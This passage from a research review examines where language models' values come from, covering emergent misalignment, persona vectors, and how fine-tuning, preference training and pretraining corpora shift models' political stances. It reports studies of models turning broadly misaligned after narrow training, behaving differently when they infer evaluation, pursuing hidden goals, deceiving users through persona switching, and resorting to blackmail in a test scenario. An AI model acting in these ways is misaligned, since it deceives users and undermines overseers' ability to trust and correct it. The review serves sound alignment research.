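Betley and colleagues ran a control in which the user asks for insecure code for a security course. The answers contained the same vulnerabilities, but the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The mixture predicts this because a helpful persona will also write insecure code for a teacher who asks for it. The three likelihoods are then about equal, so its weights hardly change. Marks and colleagues compare this training to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying.

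Researchers have since turned this into a technique called inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained on the educational version still wrote insecure code about as often as the others, so they had learned the narrow behaviour without the broad misalignment. However, the short system prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" brought back misalignment in a small fraction of answers.

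*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports an exception that is harder to explain. After GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code under a system prompt that described it as a malicious, evil assistant, it was still misaligned under some harmless system prompts, including "You are a direct, honest assistant". The theory allows for hidden misalignment, because context can change a persona's weight, but an instruction to be honest should make a malicious persona less likely. The model may have learned to associate misbehaviour with system prompts of that general form, which is more superficial than what the persona account suggests it learns.

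Nadaf could not reproduce the reversal in the behaviour of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. A finer measurement, of the first training step, did show a difference in the expected direction. Insecure code pushed the model more strongly towards misaligned answers than the same code with the educational request, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect they shared.

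### Learning from statements

If training examples work as evidence about the Assistant, plain statements about it should too. Marks and colleagues cite two experiments that support this. Lukas Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the claim that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama Nemotron model on documents stating that Llama Nemotron adds type hints to Python code only during evaluations. The model then added type hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. Developers rely on the same kind of generalisation in model spec midtraining, where they add documents about the Assistant's intended principles before fine-tuning.

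Stories about AI seem to supply characters in a similar way. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. They think it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training encouraged that goal. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a short introduction to the theory, makes the broader claim that human-like behaviour seems to be the default and not something developers have to instil. For example, one Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer.

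### Personas inside the network

Behaviour alone can't show whether a persona existed before fine-tuning, so researchers examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. Many traits correspond to a direction in the space of activations. In a technique called steering, researchers strengthen a trait by adding some of its direction to the activations while the model writes, or weaken it by subtracting some.

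Wang and colleagues used part of GPT-4o's pretraining data to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations down into separate features. They took the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice, then used steering to find the ten that most affected misalignment. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. In pretraining documents, it responds to quotes from morally questionable characters.

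Vetter and colleagues looked for the source of such features in web text. They ranked a million documents from an open corpus, a stand-in for the models' undisclosed data, by how strongly they activated the features that cause misalignment. Stories about villains, domination and harmful agency recurred near the top. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably produce emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same content did. On the persona account, this is because a cruel answer in the Assistant's own turn is much stronger evidence about the Assistant's character than a story about a villain. If so, a developer who wants to implant a persona through the corpus would also have to tie it to the Assistant. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because the pairs differed from the documents in phrasing as well as format.

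Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, used 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B to test when these directions form for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. For each trait, they had the model continue passages about a character with the trait and about one with the opposite trait. They defined the "persona vector" as the difference between the average activations in the two cases. Working vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, roughly 13 billion tokens. Vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished Instruct model. Results were similar in a second model, Apertus-8B.

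The vectors were still far from final at that point, as the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions (1 would mean the same direction). Humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. During post-training, steering towards evil or sycophancy became less effective, mainly at the DPO stage. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume". The word "only" understates the role of post-training, because any model that can write both a villain and a nurse must represent the difference between them, and an assistant's values depend on how strongly it expresses each.

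The same caution applies to moral concepts. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions. They looked for a direction matching each of the five moral concerns, or foundations, in psychology's moral foundations theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They derived the directions from short scenarios and tested them on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, the direction separated the relevant posts from a baseline of ordinary social norms. The separation was sometimes weak, with a lowest reported score of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

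Post-training then changed this structure differently in each model. It made care more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B and sanctity more distinct in Mistral 7B, but made all five foundations less distinct in Qwen2.5 7B. Steering Mistral along these directions moved its questionnaire answers about 20 times as much after post-training as before. Yu and colleagues call this selective rewiring of a structure that pretraining created. The evidence supports their view that the concepts come from pretraining. It doesn't settle where the values come from, because a model can recognise talk of sanctity without giving sanctity any weight in its own answers.

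Nadaf's experiment comes closest to showing that fine-tuning uses a persona that already exists. Nadaf ran the same responses through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, first after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and then after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the responses were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the speaker was described. Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated domains and found that the differences shared a small set of directions, or subspace.

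Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing this subspace from its activations. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, but removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model without fine-tuning raised misalignment from zero to as much as 45.4% while the answers stayed coherent.

Several things remain unsettled:

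- The subspace came from an instruction-tuned model. Pretraining may have created it, or post-training may have built or sharpened it. Nadaf calls repeating the extraction on a base model the most valuable measurement still to make.
- Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself. The procedure may have removed its ability to portray any bad character, which would be a less specific effect.
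- Removing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.
- All the results come from one model.

The first gap matters most for the question of where values come from. Marks and colleagues cite work by Christina Lu and colleagues that partly addresses it by studying the Assistant. Lu and colleagues found a direction that tracks how assistant-like a model's character is. The same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. This suggests that post-training placed the Assistant among characters the model already had. Marks and colleagues warn, however, that representations reused from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones. If so, researchers would overestimate how much models reuse.

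### Could any result refute the theory?

Assistants sometimes behave in ways no human character would. Models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that the equation was true, answered that it was false, and then apologised. Strings of near-gibberish can get some models to comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues reply that the model is simulating a character but doing it badly, just as an author who believes water boils at 50°C will write characters who believe it too.

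That is plausible for arithmetic slips, but the theory becomes hard to test if human-like behaviour counts in its favour and strange behaviour is put down to poor simulation.

Emergent misalignment raises a similar problem. Most insecure code on the web is probably written by programmers who didn't know better, so a persona theorist could have expected the training to produce a careless Assistant rather than a malicious one. The theory can easily fit either result. In the illustration, if the malicious persona's chance of writing insecure code were 0.3, the same as the careless persona's, its odds against the careless one would stay at 1 to 49 however many examples followed. Defenders can reply that the training examples repeatedly contain vulnerabilities that nobody requested, which is more likely under malice than ignorance. The bird names are also harder to explain away, because it would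 be odd if archaic names indicated the present day. But both arguments depend on likelihoods that nobody measured beforehand.

A stronger test would use the base model to estimate how strongly a behaviour is associated with other traits, and predict from that how common each trait will be after fine-tuning. One of Nadaf's experiments is a step in this direction. If bad advice is evidence about a general character, a fixed amount of it should cause more misalignment when spread over four domains than when kept to one. On the main measure, chosen in advance, the mixed training had a larger effect than adding the weight changes from four single-domain runs. On a measure that also accounted for aligned answers, the result reversed. The mixed model gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, against an average of 15.4% for the single-domain models, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

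### Agency outside the Assistant

The theory is most useful to developers if the Assistant is the only thing in the system with goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that has its own aims and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. In between, post-training might create a simple "router" that switches between personas.

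A mechanism that switches between personas could pursue a goal that none of them has. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever those Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users even though neither Alice nor Bob is dishonest.

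Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user message in which a coin toss would decide the task. Heads meant a dice problem, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result. The model continued the user's text with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. This pattern held across 50 versions of the message, whereas the pretrained model usually gave the two sides about equal probability.

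This is evidence against the strictest version of the selection view, because post-training that only chose a character for the Assistant's turns would not have changed predictions about a coin in someone else's message. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, that it may tend to produce stories that go the way the Assistant would like, or that the Assistant's traits may have spread to other characters. Outside the chat format, though, the model's text usually looks like a base model's, which they take as evidence against a shoggoth with consistent goals of its own.

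The essay *are we aligning the model or just its mask* applies this view to human feedback and written constitutions, two training methods that shape the Assistant. Shaping the Assistant well may be most of what alignment requires if the Assistant is the only source of goals, but these methods could leave any other source unchanged.

### Heavy reinforcement learning

RL can create goal-directed behaviour with no characters to draw on. Marks and colleagues point to programs that started from random parameters and reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without training on human games. So the more RL a language model receives, the less reason we have to assume that its behaviour comes from the corpus.

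Marks and colleagues give two reasons why personas might survive post-training. The first is that post-training may mostly bring out abilities the model already has. The evidence on this is mixed. In one study, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were uncommon in their pretraining data, but in another, small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. The second reason is that adapting an existing character is an easy way to fit the training data, as long as developers reward behaviour that some human-like character could plausibly show. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which produced wings and flippers by modifying the same forelimb bones.

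They expect the first reason to weaken as post-training grows and are unsure about the second. In their experience, the theory's predictions of behaviour did not get worse during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training. This is an informal impression from people who work with these models, and it is weaker evidence than a measurement across models with different amounts of RL would be.

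Later training might also change a character too much for "selection" to describe the process well. In the forelimb comparison, a flipper still has the bones of a limb but no longer works like one. RL on difficult tasks could likewise keep the Assistant while gradually changing what it treats as honest, or how much it will sacrifice to finish a job. After enough of this, the Assistant might resemble no character in the corpus, and its values would then come more from the rewards than from the character that training started with.

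## The view that later training writes the values

On the third view, a model can get its values from later training rather than from the corpus or any character in it. Pretraining teaches a model what people think about immigration or abortion, but a model can describe every position without favouring one. It starts to favour one when developers train it on example answers that favour that position, or reward it for giving such answers.

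Early tests of models' politics supported this view. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, list several such tests, including David Rozado's from 2024, and report that all found left-leaning opinions. In one from 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found a stronger lean in instruction-tuned models than in base models. They suggested that the crowdworkers who write instruction data tend to be young, well educated and liberal.

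### Comparing base models with their tuned versions

Newer comparisons also show that tuning changes models' answers. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) measured models' political stances using politicians' social media posts. Neutral answers rose from 3.1% in the base version of Gemma to 22.1% in the tuned version, from 0% to 11.4% in Llama, and from 5.1% to 16.2% in Qwen.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, ran the largest comparison. They put 242 items from the World Values Survey to 106 models, each item in 625 different contexts, and converted the answers into scores on ten basic values such as tradition, security and achievement. To separate the influences on each score v, they set up a regression:

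v = β₀ + β₁ log(number of parameters) + β₂ (instruction-tuned or not) + β₃ (model family) + error

The paper reports no coefficients or shares of variance, so it doesn't show how much size, tuning and family each explain. It does report how far each model lies from the average human respondent on a two-dimensional map of the scores.

| Model | Distance before tuning | Distance after tuning |
|---|---|---|
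| Llama 2 7B | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2.4 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.4 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.6 | 1.8 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tuning recipe determines which way a model's values move. However, tuning moved the smallest Qwen3 model away from the human average and the two larger ones towards it, which complicates that conclusion. The mapping method also preserves neighbourhoods better than distances, so the exact numbers should be given little weight. Even so, the table is hard to reconcile with the idea that tuning only refines values the base model already had.

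Released models differ in too many ways to show what caused the change. Finding the cause requires fine-tuning the same base model on different data.

### What fine-tuning does to a stance

Bhatia and colleagues did this in *Value Drifts* with four base models: Llama 3 at 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 at 4 and 8 billion. They fine-tuned each on two popular datasets, WildChat and Alpaca. WildChat's training split has about 256,000 real conversations between users and OpenAI's chatbots. Alpaca has about 47,000 task-oriented examples written by an earlier OpenAI model. Neither dataset's creators set out to teach political opinions.

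During training they repeatedly measured each model's stance distribution with their 550 value-laden questions, and they tracked its movement in two ways:

- **Drift magnitude** is the change in a stance's average probability between the start and end of a training stage. If neutral answers go from 0.30 to 0.50, the magnitude is 0.20.
- **Drift time** is the fraction of the stage's steps that the stance needs to come within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point.

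On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama 3 3B's answers by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Alpaca barely changed the neutral share (0.01) and raised support by 0.15, so opposition must have fallen by about 0.16, since the three shares add up to 1. The datasets lean the same way. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. The general pattern held for the other models and topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged 25,000 of the responses and agreed with GPT-4o, the original judge, on 93% of them.

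The drift time of 9% of the training steps makes the change look faster than it was. Training went through WildChat three times, so those steps covered about 69,000 examples, more than the whole Alpaca set. That is still tiny next to a pretraining corpus, and few of those examples concern immigration.

This result counts against the strict corpus view. If the corpus determined values in the sense defined at the start, swapping one ordinary fine-tuning set for another should hardly matter, but here it changed the most common kind of answer. The result doesn't show that pretraining is unimportant, because Bhatia and colleagues never varied the corpus.

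Google DeepMind's interpretability team found something similar in much larger models, in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026). The team applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On tests of ethical dilemmas, refusals and cheating at programming tasks, these models behaved much like the production versions, which had also been through RL. The team hadn't expected this, and limits the claim to Gemini. The comparison shows that RL added little, but not how much of the behavior came from pretraining and how much from fine-tuning.

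### When preference training matters

After fine-tuning, Bhatia and colleagues trained the models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They used three methods: DPO; proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of RL with a reward model and a KL penalty; and SimPO, a relative of DPO that drops the comparison with the model's earlier state. They describe the resulting drift as minimal. These are the changes in the neutral share of answers after training on UltraFeedback:

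| Method | Abortion | Immigration | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| DPO | −0.13 | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| SimPO | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

With PPO and SimPO, support gained nearly all of what neutrality lost. With DPO, opposition gained most of what neutrality lost on immigration and climate change, while support and opposition gained about equally on abortion.

Some of these changes were too large to call "minimal". SimPO raised support on climate change by 0.27, more than the 0.15 that counted as a real effect of Alpaca on immigration. The evidence supports the weaker claim that these datasets usually moved stances less than WildChat did.

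The proposed explanation is more convincing. In both datasets, the chosen and rejected answers mostly take similar positions and differ in length, tone or style. Under the reweighting formula, a reward that is equal for two opinions leaves their odds unchanged.

To test this, the team built preference data with a deliberate "value gap". For 9,453 prompts, another model wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it, and the researchers labelled one side as preferred. When they preferred support for immigration, DPO raised Llama 3 3B's support by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15, while PPO left it unchanged. When they preferred opposition, a stance the model rarely took after fine-tuning, DPO moved the model only partway, and opposition didn't become its main stance. PPO could produce larger changes when the KL penalty was weaker.

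So preference training can change values if its data differ in values, and ordinary data sometimes do. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels followed Olmo 3 7B Instruct through its actual post-training and found that safety-related values rose during supervised fine-tuning, then fell during DPO. Without training anything, they could predict the DPO changes fairly well from how the model's activations differed across the preference data (a rank correlation of 0.74). A longer write-up, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, describes some of the changes as possibly unintended.

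Changes like these can reach well beyond the training text. Weeber and colleagues used DPO on English party manifestos to push two multilingual models politically left or right. The models' opinions shifted almost equally in German, French, Spanish and Italian. Even before this training, the models they tested gave much the same opinions in all five languages, although surveys show that speakers of those languages differ. A simple corpus view would predict more variety between languages, unless English text dominates what a model learns about politics.

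### Training traits directly with reinforcement learning

If ordinary RL changes values little because it rarely rewards them, rewarding them directly should do more. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They wrote realistic conversations that test traits such as honesty, openness to correction, fairness and concern for human welfare, often under pressure. In one type, the model has to admit uncertainty instead of overstating a scientific conclusion. They mixed a small amount of this data into an otherwise standard RL run and compared the resulting model with one that had the same starting point and amount of RL computation.

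The trained model did better on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, including tests of deception, reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) and harmful advice. Training only on health conversations also improved behaviour on other subjects, and training with no health or science conversations still improved answers about health.

This is the best evidence that RL can change values broadly and on purpose, but it doesn't show that RL creates them. A small amount of data improved dozens of unrelated behaviours, which looks a lot like emergent misalignment in reverse, and Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that RL may entrench a beneficial persona. If so, RL makes a character from the corpus dominant, as the repertoire view says. Better evidence for new values would be a trained model that combines attitudes the base model never links, but the experiment didn't test for this.

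### Weak opinions or poor answers?

The later-training view relies on the observation that base models show weak or inconsistent opinions, but these models may have absorbed opinions and simply be bad at questionnaires. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) found that the base version of OLMo answered "no" to all 1,222 questions. A model that rejects every statement gets a centrist score on a test where half the statements are left-wing and half are right-wing. The base version of Llama 70B was less extreme but hardly distinguished between questions. Its probability of answering "yes" averaged 55%, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, compared with a standard deviation of 41 points for the tuned version.

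Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, had the same problem. All their training sequences begin with supervised fine-tuning, because without it the models don't reliably give an option number. So when a clear opinion appears after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning may have taught the model the opinion or only how to answer. Ceron and colleagues also found some evidence that base models have opinions, because the stances of most of the base models they tested correlate strongly with the political skew of their corpora.

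The objection also applies to *Value Drifts*, but with less force. Some of the early movement could come from base models learning to answer questions at all, but that can't explain the difference between WildChat and Alpaca. Both datasets teach it, yet starting from the same base model, one raised neutral answers by 0.38 and the other by 0.01.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on survey questions where Democrats and Republicans give different majority answers, using eleven mixtures of the two. The resulting models sided with Democrats anywhere from 0% to 99% of the time, mostly exaggerating the mixture they were trained on. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture brought all eleven back to the middle, while DPO on balanced data changed them little. Fine-tuning evidently overrode whatever opinions the base model had. However, these scores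 come from paraphrases of questions the models had trained on, and the shift was smaller on new questions. The experiment also differs from ordinary post-training, so it is better evidence of how far fine-tuning can move a model than of what usually moves one.

### Values borrowed from other models

The example answers used in fine-tuning increasingly come from other language models. WildChat contains conversations with GPT-3.5, which had a reputation for cautious, neutral replies, and Bhatia and colleagues suggest that this is why models trained on WildChat become neutral. On this explanation, fine-tuning did make the models neutral, but the neutrality came from GPT-3.5, which had its own pretraining corpus and post-training.

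A second report from Google DeepMind's team, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), shows how such copying works. After its normal fine-tuning, Gemini 3 Flash tended to doubt that the year was 2026, resort to blackmail in a contrived test scenario, and express negative emotion when users kept telling it that it was wrong. The team trained the pretrained Gemini on answers that different "teacher" models gave to the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data.

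The date confusion and the blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the teacher, but not when the student was trained on Olmo's original answers, which other models had written. When Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 wrote the answers, the student's scores again broadly followed the teacher's. For these two traits, which model wrote the answers mattered more than the base model or the prompts.

About 5% of the prompts involved role-play. Using Gemini's answers for only those prompts produced blackmail, and replacing only those answers with Olmo's removed it. But the blackmail remained when the team dropped the role-play prompts and kept Gemini's answers to the rest. Either milder versions of the behavior survive elsewhere in the data, or the model infers from the remaining answers what sort of assistant writes them. Liu and colleagues similarly found that political preferences passed from teacher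 to student even when the training text contained no explicit opinion questions.

The negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed, whichever model wrote the answers. The pretrained model may also matter, because Gemini still showed more negative emotion than Olmo after both had trained on the same Olmo data.

Borrowing values from a teacher model only partly supports the corpus view. It shows that a corpus can influence a model that never trained on it, as can also happen through the reward models of Christian and colleagues. But the teacher's values may equally come from its developer's post-training. GPT-3.5's caution probably comes more from OpenAI's choices than from the average opinion on the web. Either way, developers are making a choice about values when they choose who writes the example answers.

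### A new value or a new default?

The remaining objection is that post-training may change what a model says first and leave the older disposition in place. A rise in neutral answers doesn't show whether this has happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model supports a policy 45% of the time, opposes it 30% and is neutral 25%. After tuning it is neutral 63% of the time, the same rise of 0.38 that WildChat produced. If tuning only added a habit of not taking sides, the other 37% would keep the old ratio of 3 to 2, with about 22% support and 15% opposition. If tuning also changed the stance, the split might be 32% support and 5% opposition. The neutral share is 63% in both cases.

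Tam's finding that Llama 3.1 8B gives balanced answers while keeping its internal partisan structure fits the first case, and elasticity suggests that the habit of giving balanced answers could weaken under further training. Alpaca's effect is harder to explain as reticence, since support for immigration replaced opposition while neutrality did not change. But Alpaca's answers are supportive on most topics, so the models may have learned to be agreeable rather than to favour immigration.

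Liu and colleagues tested how easily preferences from different stages of training can be changed. They took models that favoured Republican answers after two-stage training and tried to change those answers with five interventions, three applied while the model was running and two that altered its weights. Models that had favoured Republican answers since their first stage of fine-tuning changed between 0% and 20% of their answers, depending on the intervention. Those that had started out neutral changed between 2% and 36%, and were less stable under every intervention. Both stages were post-training, so the extra stability of early preferences may not extend to what a model learned from its pretraining data.

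Prompts can also substantially change the values a tuned model expresses. Zhang and colleagues compared prompting, step-by-step reasoning and further training on two small tuned models. For most of the ten values, a prompt alone produced a shift larger than their threshold, which they based on typical differences between national populations. If a paragraph of instructions can do that, much of what surveys of tuned models measure is the models' default behavior.

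Some defaults resist change better than others. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used prompts that push a model towards harmful behaviour, the model with trait training deteriorated less than its equally trained baseline, and it still responded normally to prompts asking for helpful behaviour. It also deteriorated less when they fine-tuned it on bad medical advice, especially outside medicine. But the baseline in that second test had received no RL, so the extra resistance might come from RL in general. Later training can also weaken what earlier training added. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) found that training for helpfulness eroded previously trained compassion for animals, while training on code preserved it.

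## Do a model's opinions match their frequency in the corpus?

Taken literally, the corpus view predicts that if 70% of the documents that take a side on immigration support it, the finished model will support it about 70% of the time. An ideal next-token predictor would do this when the context gave no clue about who was speaking. To test the prediction, researchers have to count the opinions in a corpus and then measure those of a model trained on it.

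### Counting opinions in open corpora

Ceron and colleagues made both measurements for three models whose pretraining data is public and doesn't overlap: Olmo 3 7B, Falcon 2 11B and Pythia 12B. They analysed random samples of about 175,000 to 474,000 English documents from each pretraining corpus, leaving out the code and mathematics portions. Two language models then classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, counting text with no political content as neutral. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the stances in each dataset and those of the model at that stage, with its 95% confidence interval.

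| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 (0.62 to 0.99) |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 (0.59 to 0.98) |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 (0.46 to 0.98) |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 (−0.09 to 0.93) |
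| SFT data | Olmo 3 post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 (0.80 to 0.99) |
| DPO data | Olmo 3 post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 (0.67 to 0.99) |

About 5% of the pretraining documents had a political leaning, and in every dataset more of them leaned left than right. The post-training data contained about half as much political text, but it leaned left much more strongly. The true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents may be even higher, because the classifier recognised 75% of the right-leaning articles in a test set of US news but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

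As a check that depends less on the classifier, the team matched documents' web addresses to a list of 94 popular US news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of the matched documents, depending on the corpus. However, 74 of the 94 outlets lean left, so a corpus that drew equally on all of them would get 79% of its matched documents from left-leaning outlets.

The left and right counts also depend on what people choose to write about. Renewable energy and minority rights, for example, appeared mainly in left-leaning documents, while taxation, gun laws and Christianity appeared mainly in right-leaning ones. Ceron and colleagues therefore also measured stances on eight policy issues. Four are positions usually associated with the left: a larger welfare state, an open foreign policy, stronger environmental protection and a liberal society. The other four are usually associated with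 the right: free-market economics, law and order, restraint in public spending and restrictive migration policy.

In their sample of the Pile, 1,061 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 313 opposed it. The stance score is the difference divided by the sum:

(1,061 − 313) / (1,061 + 313) = 748 / 1,374 ≈ 0.54

Restrictive migration policy had 459 supporting documents and 533 opposing ones, for a score of −0.07, which is close to an even split. The researchers scored the models on the same eight issues, using the models' answers to statements from voting-advice websites, and correlated these scores with the documents' scores.

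The base version of Olmo 3 already had a correlation of 0.92 with its pretraining corpus. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's correlation with the fine-tuning data was only slightly higher, at 0.96. Ceron and colleagues take this as a sign that the match between data and model forms during pretraining. Pythia's correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant, which they attribute to its many invalid answers.

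### What the correlations can show

Each correlation is based on only eight points, one per issue, so the intervals are wide. Falcon's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98.

The wording of the issues creates a more serious problem. A left-leaning corpus will have positive scores on the first four issues and negative scores on the other four. So will any left-leaning model, however strongly it leans on each issue, and this shared pattern of signs is enough to produce a high correlation. From the published counts for RefinedWeb, we can calculate that an imaginary model that takes the left-leaning side of every issue with equal strength would have a correlation of 0.91 with that corpus. Falcon, which was trained on RefinedWeb, has a correlation of 0.88. The figures are good evidence that the models lean the same way as their corpora, but very weak evidence that the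 strength of a model's lean on each issue matches its corpus.

The corpora also resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96. Olmo's base model has a correlation of 0.92 with Dolma 3, and Dolma 3 has a correlation of 0.96 with RefinedWeb. Given those two figures, the correlation between Olmo and RefinedWeb must be between 0.76 and 0.99, even though Olmo never trained on RefinedWeb. The similarity between corpora may help explain why models from different developers give similar political answers. But it also makes it hard to attribute a model's opinions to its own training data rather than to features that all large web corpora share.

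The issues on which the corpora differ would make a better test. RefinedWeb and the Pile differ significantly from both of Olmo's corpora in the strength of their stance on foreign policy and free-market economics. If the models differed on those two issues in the same direction as the corpora do, and by similar amounts, that would be more convincing than any correlation across all eight issues.

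Correlation also ignores scale. Suppose the documents score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three issues, and the model scores 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The correlation is 1, yet 55% to 65% of the documents support each position, while the model supports them 65% to 95% of the time. The literal prediction requires the scores to be equal, but a model that greatly exaggerated the majority view could still pass a correlation test.

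Finally, some other factor could influence both the text and the model's opinions. Accurate writing about the climate may support environmental regulation more often than inaccurate writing does, and a model could reach the same stance from the facts it learned, regardless of how many documents take each side. Developers also filter for well-written text, which may have its own political slant. Ceron and colleagues describe their correlations as associative rather than causal and leave the relation between political stance and factual accuracy to future work.

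*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these problems. It uses 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty, taken from a survey in which at least 1,500 people gave their view of each decision. The researchers searched five open corpora for documents about each case and had Llama 3 70B rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly each document supported the court's decision. They then compared the ratings with 30 answers per case from each of eight models.

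The models' answers strongly reflected the leanings of the corpora but did not align strongly with the survey respondents' opinions. This counts somewhat against the rival explanation that the models simply leaned left, because left-leaning models should also have resembled the Democrats in the survey.

The study has weaknesses too. The researchers measured the exact training corpus for only the two OLMo models, and for the others they used the nearest public approximation or had no corpus at all. Llama 3 70B, which rated the documents, was also one of the eight models tested, so any slant in how it reads political text could affect both the ratings and its own test results. On 80 documents that people also rated, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with theirs. Xu and colleagues also looked for a correlation with the models' post-training data and found no significant one, whereas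 Ceron and colleagues found their highest correlation with post-training data.

Some of the skew in a corpus may be deliberate. Ceron and colleagues cite *State media control influences large language models* (2026), in which Waight and colleagues examined Chinese state-media material in an open dataset. Propaganda is a promising subject to study because researchers know who produced the text and can look for its specific claims in a model's answers.

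### Tracing predictions to exact counts

Single tokens are much easier to count than opinions. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, used them to test how closely models follow their training data. For a context s that occurs in the corpus, the empirical probability of the next token w is

p(w | s) = (number of times s is followed by w) / (number of times s occurs)

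This is the distribution an ideal predictor would learn. Izzo compared it with the predictions of Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. Izzo measured the difference as total variation distance, the amount of probability that would have to move to make two distributions identical. If the corpus splits 70/30 between two continuations and the model predicts 80/20, the distance is 0.1.

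For 20% of the roughly 84,000 contexts in the main sample, the distance was at most 0.0056, almost a perfect match. Izzo balanced the sample across lengths and frequencies, so the 20% figure doesn't apply to ordinary text. Agreement generally improved with model size and training. The best matches were mostly templates and code, where only one continuation was likely. Many of the worst were contexts that occurred only once or twice. For many of these, the corpus contained only one continuation, but the model reasonably spread its probability over other plausible ones.

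Izzo also found large mismatches for contexts that were common in the corpus. Among contexts that occurred at least 10,000 times, the 12-billion-parameter model matched the corpus less closely when the continuations were more varied, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between variety and distance. For example, one short markup tag occurred 18,562 times, but the distance was still 0.77.

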